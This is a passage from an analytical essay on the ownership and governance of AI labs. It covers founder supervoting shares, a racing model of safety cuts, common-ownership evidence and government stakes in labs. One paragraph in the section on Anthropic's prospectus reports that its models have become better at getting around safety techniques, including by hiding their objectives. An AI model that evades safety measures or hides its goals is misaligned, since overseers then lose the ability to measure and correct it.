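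Ordinary shareholders can also sell a company to someone with a different mission. In 2022, Elon Musk offered $44 billion for Twitter, which had one class of stock and no controlling founder. His offer was 38% above the share price before he revealed his stake. The directors first tried to block him, then accepted, and the shareholders approved the sale. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that Anthropic's founders wanted their extra votes to protect them from this kind of outside pressure.

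Investors in companies with unequal voting rights haven't necessarily done badly. Ritter found that since 1980, technology companies listing with more than one share class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of the most promising companies can demand the most control, so their extra votes may not have caused the higher returns. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste found that companies with unequal votes start out more highly valued than similar companies, but the advantage tends to disappear six to nine years after listing.

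Critics reply that if shareholders can't interfere with a good decision, they can't correct a bad one either. Meta lost more than $70 billion on virtual reality and related products between 2020 and 2025. Many shareholders objected, but Zuckerberg had enough votes to overrule them. Anthropic's founders could use their majority to defend the company's mission against investors, or to protect their own positions after they had stopped serving that mission. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which.

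The trust is a partial check on Anthropic's founders, and founders at Meta and SpaceX face nothing like it. But Anthropic's founders helped to choose the first trustees. Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". It may work, and the present trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman who hardly needs the founders' approval. Still, nobody outside the company can end the arrangement.

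In shareholder votes, pension and state funds have mostly asked for reports, not for higher profits at any cost, so they may threaten a company's mission less than founders fear. But they have lost nearly every time, including at companies where no founder could outvote them. Replacing Anthropic's structure with one vote per share would give much of the power to a few index fund managers, who usually vote with management.

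A more modest reform would be a time limit on unequal voting rights. The Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include large US pension funds, wants these rights to end within seven years of listing unless shareholders renew them. Anthropic's founders would then have until late 2033 to show that outsiders could trust them. At present, their control ends only when most of them have left, which could take decades.

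A government that wants a say could also ask for the right to nominate one of the five trustees in return for public money or a large contract. An independent panel could choose the nominee so that the seat didn't go to a political ally. A trustee seat would give the public more influence than $55 billion of Class A stock, because one trustee has a fifth of the vote for four directors, who make up the majority of the board, while the 5% fund has 2.5% of the vote for the other three. The founders would have little reason to agree, though, unless they needed something from the government.

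## Whether wider ownership makes AI companies more careful

Outside shareholders rarely win a vote at an AI company, but ownership could still affect safety by changing what people stand to gain or lose. A lab that profits from a rival's success has less reason to rush, and an investor with shares across the whole stock market loses money when a lab damages other businesses. A government with shares could also insist on safety tests. Critics expect government ownership to weaken safety instead, because the state would lose money whenever it delayed a model.

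### A race between two labs

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

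A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. A company that cares only about money has an enmity of 1 if its owners earn nothing from a rival's success, even if it doesn't dislike the rival.

Suppose there are *n* teams, and none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. Capabilities fall at random between 0 and μ, so a small μ means that skimping on safety matters more than skill. If a team lowers *s* by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/*n*. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the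 cost:

*s* = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*), or 1 if that is larger than 1

Kestrel, the invented company from earlier, is racing a rival called Merlin for a prize of $100, and μ is 1. With separate owners, *e* is 1 and both companies choose *s* = 0.5, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. Each company's owners get $25 on average.

Now suppose the two groups of owners swap a fifth of their shares. Kestrel's original owners, who still control it, get $80 if Kestrel succeeds and $20 if Merlin does. Merlin's success is worth a quarter as much to them as Kestrel's, so *e* falls to 0.75. Both companies raise *s* to two thirds, the chance of disaster drops to 33%, and each group's expected return is about $33. The swap makes both groups safer and raises their expected returns, so they have a reason to agree to it.

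Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by merging projects, sharing technology and building trust. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* uses their model to study profit pledges. A share swap would also work through the enmity term in the formula, but its effect depends on what the labs know about each other. The table applies the paper's formulas to Kestrel and Merlin.

| Shares swapped | Enmity | Chance of disaster if neither lab knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If each knows both |
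|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 10% | 0.89 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 20% | 0.75 | 33% | 62% | 56% |
| One third | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the last column, the stronger lab always wins, but it takes only as much care as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.3, it chooses *s* = 0.3 if the owners are separate and 0.4 if they have swapped a fifth of their shares. Swapping shares still helps, but much less than in the first example. This column is the closest to real labs, because independent testers rank their models soon after release. The percentages depend on the choice of μ and on the assumption that safety work never makes a product better, so they are not forecasts.

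### Who would share in a rival's success

The model's premise has some support. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will accept outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but won't slow the development of its most capable models unless the rest of the industry does too.

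*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested the idea with people playing a simplified race. Players responded to their opponent's last move, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This suggests that a stake in the leading lab might do the most good if the second-place lab held it. However, the experiment offers no direct evidence on shared ownership, and players in a game risk much less than a company does.

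Existing stakes between the labs are mostly one-way. Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic. If success were worth the same to both companies, Google's enmity towards Anthropic would be about 0.87. Anthropic owns no part of Alphabet, so its enmity towards Google would still be 1.

Someone who owns the same percentage of every lab has no financial reason to want one to beat another, but savers with index funds don't decide when a model is ready. Anthropic's founders and Elon Musk control their companies and have far more money in them than in rival labs. They are also motivated by more than money. A founder who believes that a rival would use powerful AI badly may want to beat it even after exchanging half their shares for shares in that rival.

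Wider ownership could make the race more dangerous if it financed new labs. In the first example, with no shared ownership, increasing the number of labs from two to four raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 75%. A sovereign wealth fund reduces its own enmity when it buys existing shares in two labs, but adds a competitor when it finances a new national lab.

### Owners of the whole market

An index fund has a different reason to want caution, since it also owns the companies that a lab's model could harm. Suppose a lab can release a model now or spend six months fixing a security flaw. Releasing it now would add $10 billion to the lab's value, but the resulting hacks would cause an expected $30 billion of damage to other listed companies. An investor who owns 1% of the lab and nothing else would gain $100 million from the early release, while a fund that owns 1% of every listed company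 would have an expected loss of $200 million.

The difference is largest when the harm exceeds what the lab is worth. If Anthropic's models did $5 trillion of damage, its shareholders could lose only their shares, worth $1.58 trillion on 3 December. Much of the remaining loss would fall on other companies and their owners. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may lack the capacity to cover an AI catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

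But the fund also owns companies that would use the model. If an early release added $50 billion to their value by raising their profits, the fund would want it even more than the lab's own shareholders would. Harm to people also affects the fund's returns only if it reduces profits, and a company that replaces half its staff with AI may be worth more to its shareholders. So an owner of the whole market has good reason to worry about cyberattacks and financial crashes, but much less reason to worry about unemployment.

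### Do companies respond to their shareholders' other investments?

Economists have mostly tested this by looking at prices. If the same funds own two competing airlines, a fare war costs those funds money. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu compared changes in fares on individual US routes with changes in the overlap between the competing airlines' shareholders. They also looked at BlackRock's 2009 purchase of the fund manager Barclays Global Investors, which changed the overlap for reasons that had little to do with airlines. They estimated that common ownership raised fares by 3% to 7%.

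That is bad for passengers, but it gives some support to the argument that wider ownership makes AI companies more careful. A company that competes less on price because of its shareholders' other investments might also be less rushed in releasing a model. But weaker competition could also mean higher prices for AI customers.

Later studies have weakened the finding. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone (2022) pointed out that the measure of common ownership combines shareholders' stakes with each airline's share of the passengers on a route. They found that the link with fares came from the passenger shares, not from who owned the airlines. Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson (2021) studied breakfast cereal, another industry whose companies share many owners. A model in which companies ignore their shareholders' other investments fitted cereal prices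 better than one in which companies take them into account.

It is also unclear how shareholders would soften competition, since index fund managers don't set fares. Miguel Antón and colleagues (2023) suggest that fund managers don't need to give companies instructions. They found that executives' pay depended less on their own company's performance where competitors shared more owners, which gives executives less reason to compete for customers. This mechanism would have little effect at a lab whose founders own billions of dollars of its stock.

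Evidence on pollution is more relevant to safety, because most of the harm from pollution falls on people outside the company. Azar and three colleagues found in 2021 that companies in which BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street owned more shares later emitted less carbon. This doesn't prove that the fund managers caused the cuts, since large companies also face more pressure from governments and the press. But that same year, the three managers helped a small hedge fund, Engine No. 1, win three seats on ExxonMobil's board after it campaigned over the company's climate strategy. Vanguard's voting record in 2024 showed that this support didn't last.

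Large investors can sometimes make a company more careful when they try, but there is little reason to expect companies to become more careful just because people own index funds.

### Safety as a condition of public investment

When a government acquires a stake, it could negotiate safety terms such as independent testing or a right to delay dangerous models. It could enforce those terms as a contract, without having to win a shareholder vote. Senator Sanders's fund would rely on votes and board seats instead.

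Governments don't need shares to make such demands. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) proposes also attaching conditions to public computing, energy, research grants and defense contracts. In return, companies could support safety testing and keep essential safety documents with a third party in case the companies fail.

The US government has already delayed an OpenAI model without owning any of the company, and a 5% stake would have added little to its power in that case. According to *The Shareholder's Brake*, an essay from the forecasting firm Scenarica Intelligence, the White House asked OpenAI in June 2026 to slow the release of GPT-5.6, which had crossed the company's own threshold for high risk in cybersecurity. OpenAI gave the model to about twenty vetted partners and held back the wider release during a government review. An executive order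 earlier that month had set up a process for officials to examine new models for up to 30 days before launch.

A public owner might also demand less caution, because public ownership gives power to whoever is in office. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals court upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. If the government had held half of Anthropic's votes, it could have tried to replace the directors instead of going to court.

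### What a delay costs a government with shares

*The Shareholder's Brake* explains how owning shares could also make a government less willing to regulate. Suppose officials want to delay an OpenAI model by six months, and the news cuts the company's value by 10%. At the March valuation of $852 billion, a public fund with a 5% stake would lose about $4.3 billion, or $12 per resident. With a 50% stake, it would lose about $43 billion, or $125 per resident. The fund's managers could object without being corrupt, because their job is to protect the fund's value.

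The corporate tax already gives the government 21 cents of each extra dollar of taxable profit. A 5% stake, as in OpenAI's proposal, would add a claim on about 4 of the remaining 79 cents, for a total of about 25. The 50% stake in Sanders's bill would raise the total to about 60 cents. Even a small stake could influence officials more than an extra 4 cents of tax would, because a falling share price is much easier to see than lost tax revenue.

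### Public power plants and water utilities

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), by David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro, provides some of the best evidence on how governments regulate public owners. It compares publicly and privately owned facilities in the US under two environmental laws, using data on more than 3,000 power plants, 1,000 hospitals and 4,200 water utilities. The table shows how the public facilities differed from the private ones.

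| | Power plants and hospitals (Clean Air Act) | Water utilities (Safe Drinking Water Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the main rules | 9% more likely to be out of compliance | 14% more health violations |
| Other violations | 20% more likely to commit a high-priority violation | 29% more likely to break monitoring rules |
| Penalties after a violation | 20% less likely to pay a fine | 3% less likely to face formal enforcement |

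Konisky and Teodoro argue that fines work less well on public bodies than on private companies. A company's owners lose money when it pays a fine, while a city can pass the cost on to residents through taxes or bills. A city can also complain to politicians, who may put pressure on the regulator.

The study is a serious warning for anyone who expects public ownership to improve behavior, but it doesn't test the situation OpenAI proposed. Cities and other public bodies ran most of these facilities themselves, whereas a government that owned 5% of a lab wouldn't run it. The regulators were usually state or federal agencies with no financial stake in the plants, so a desire for profit can't explain their leniency. The results apply better to a lab in which the government owns half the shares and chooses many of the directors.

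### Banks, cars and oil

National governments have also owned companies they regulate. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Treasury's main program for buying bank shares put about $205 billion into 707 banks, mostly in exchange for non-voting stock. Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura (2014) found that these banks then made riskier loans and bought riskier securities, although the ratios regulators used to judge their safety improved. But Allen Berger, Raluca Roman and John Sedunov (2020) found that the money made a collapse of the whole financial system less likely.

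Neither result isolates the effect of having the government as a shareholder. The banks were also being rescued, and bankers who expect another rescue may take more risks whoever owns the shares.

State ownership didn't stop British regulators from fining the Royal Bank of Scotland £87.5 million in February 2013 for rigging Libor, a key interest rate. Taxpayers owned more than 80% of the bank at the time. A separate company, UK Financial Investments, managed the government's shares, so the officials who imposed the fine weren't responsible for the value of the stake.

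The case of General Motors is harder to interpret. US safety officials considered investigating airbag failures in some of its small cars in 2007 and again in 2010, but decided against it both times. GM later linked the failures to a faulty ignition switch, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. The government was GM's largest shareholder in 2010, which may have influenced the second decision, but it owned no shares when officials made the first.

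Norway has had this conflict for longer. The state owns 67% of the oil company Equinor, formerly Statoil, and takes 78% of oil companies' profits in tax. It also regulates their safety, but since 2004 it has kept the safety regulator separate from the agency that manages oil resources. In November 2004, gas escaped from a well under Statoil's Snorre A platform and could have caused a major disaster. The regulator published a severely critical report, and prosecutors fined the company 80 million kroner.

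Norway has been less willing to limit the industry itself. It still offers new areas for exploration, even though its government wants the world to cut carbon emissions. The state has a strong reason to prevent platform accidents, which can kill Norwegian workers and stop production, but most of the damage from burning the oil falls on other countries. A government with AI shares might likewise be strict about a flaw that would embarrass a lab next month, but reluctant to slow the whole industry because of a danger that is uncertain or mostly affects foreigners.

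### Voters who receive a dividend

A dividend could create the same conflict among voters. If new safety rules cut AI companies' value by 10%, the yearly payment from a 5% stake in Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX would drop from $35 to about $31.50, and few people would change their vote over $3.50. Under Sanders's bill, the payment would fall from $1,020 to about $918, which a family of four would notice.

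Even small investments can affect how people vote. In *Valuing Peace* (2019), Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo randomly gave some Israelis financial assets to trade before the 2015 election. This raised support for parties that favored the peace process by 4 to 6 percentage points, apparently because participants started to think more about what conflict costs the economy.

That experiment suggests that voters with AI shares would pay more attention to AI policy, but it doesn't show which side they would take. Some might oppose a delay because it would reduce their dividend, while others might want stricter rules to prevent an accident that would make their shares worthless. People may also ignore payments that are small or hard to see. Matto Mildenberger and colleagues (2022) found that carbon tax rebates in Canada and Switzerland had done little to increase support for the taxes, partly because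 many people didn't know how much they were getting.

Alaska's voters have often sided with the oil industry. In 2020 about 58% rejected higher taxes on the state's largest oil fields. But oil companies spent heavily on the campaign, and many Alaskans depend on the industry for work. Higher taxes could also have paid for a bigger dividend. The vote is therefore weak evidence about whether the dividend made people friendlier to oil.

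### What Anthropic tells its investors

Anthropic's listing shows what investors will accept when a company warns them about safety. Anthropic says in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people inside the company share this concern. It also says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so the company may become less able to measure how safe they are. Nolan counts about 94 pages of risks in the roughly 300-page filing.

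Anthropic points to its culture as well as its legal duty to weigh the public benefit. At the listing, Dario Amodei said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of the company from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

It is less clear how much profit Anthropic would give up. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so that Anthropic looks more like a normal business. Experts quoted in *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom* (Ortutay, 2026) say the company has wide freedom to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the prospectus has little on the risks to anyone but investors, and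 argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus for the public.

A prospectus exists largely to protect a company from lawsuits by disappointed shareholders, so its warnings are weak evidence of how the company will behave. Investors' response is more informative. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that Anthropic's duty to the public might lead some investors to pay less for its stock. If they did, the discount was too small to prevent a record IPO. Buyers may have trusted Anthropic's caution or assumed it would never cost them much.

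### Have investors pushed labs to be more or less careful?

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest recent test. Reuters reported in March 2026 that some investors were pressing the company to calm the conflict. Anthropic sued instead, and it still raised money at a much higher valuation in May. This suggests that a lab with strong sales can resist investors who prefer a compromise, though a weaker company might not be able to.

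Some critics also see investors' influence in Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that Anthropic dropped the commitment on 24 February 2026, the same month it raised $30 billion. The essay also notes that SaferAI, which grades companies' risk management, had lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later.

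Anthropic was raising money so often that almost any decision would have fallen close to a funding round, so the timing doesn't show that investors asked for the change. Competition from labs that had made no such promise could explain the change just as well, which would support the race model more than a theory about shareholders.

Owners have overridden a company's mission elsewhere. A paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, described in Fortune, lists only three companies that gave guardians of their mission the power to override investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board to protect the ice cream maker's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling in Israeli settlements, but a year later Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company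 that kept the sales going. OpenAI's nonprofit board lost a dispute with staff and investors in 2023. Three companies are too few to establish a pattern, but two of them show that formal powers may not protect a mission in a serious disagreement about money.

### Reducing the conflict

Kalash accepts that governments may own AI shares but wants them to be passive investors. A separate fund would hold shares with few or no votes, and any public directors would be independent. Ministries that regulate or buy AI would have no control over the fund. The evidence is stronger for some of these choices than for others.

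| Design | How it could help | How strong the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Non-voting shares | Politicians can't use the stake to direct the company | Weak. The US bank stakes were mostly non-voting, but the government still had money at risk |
| Independent trustees | The people who manage the shares don't answer to the officials who make the rules | Weak to moderate. Britain fined a bank it owned, but this is one case |
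| A broad fund | A delay at one lab has little effect on the fund or the dividend | Strong as arithmetic, but untested as a way to change officials' behavior |
| Separate regulators | The agency that enforces the rules isn't responsible for the fund's returns | Moderate but mixed. Norway's experience is encouraging, while Konisky and Teodoro found leniency even where regulators were separate |

A broad fund is the easiest protection to justify. If labs make up 5% of the fund and lose a tenth of their value, the fund loses 0.5%. A $1,020 dividend would then fall by about $5, compared with $102 if the fund held only labs. The fund would also own companies that a dangerous model might damage, so its managers would have some reason to support caution.

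Non-voting shares stop a government from using its stake to push for a reckless release or a military contract, but they also stop it from voting for more caution. A government could avoid this tradeoff by holding non-voting shares and putting its safety requirements in a law that covers every lab, including those in which it owns nothing.
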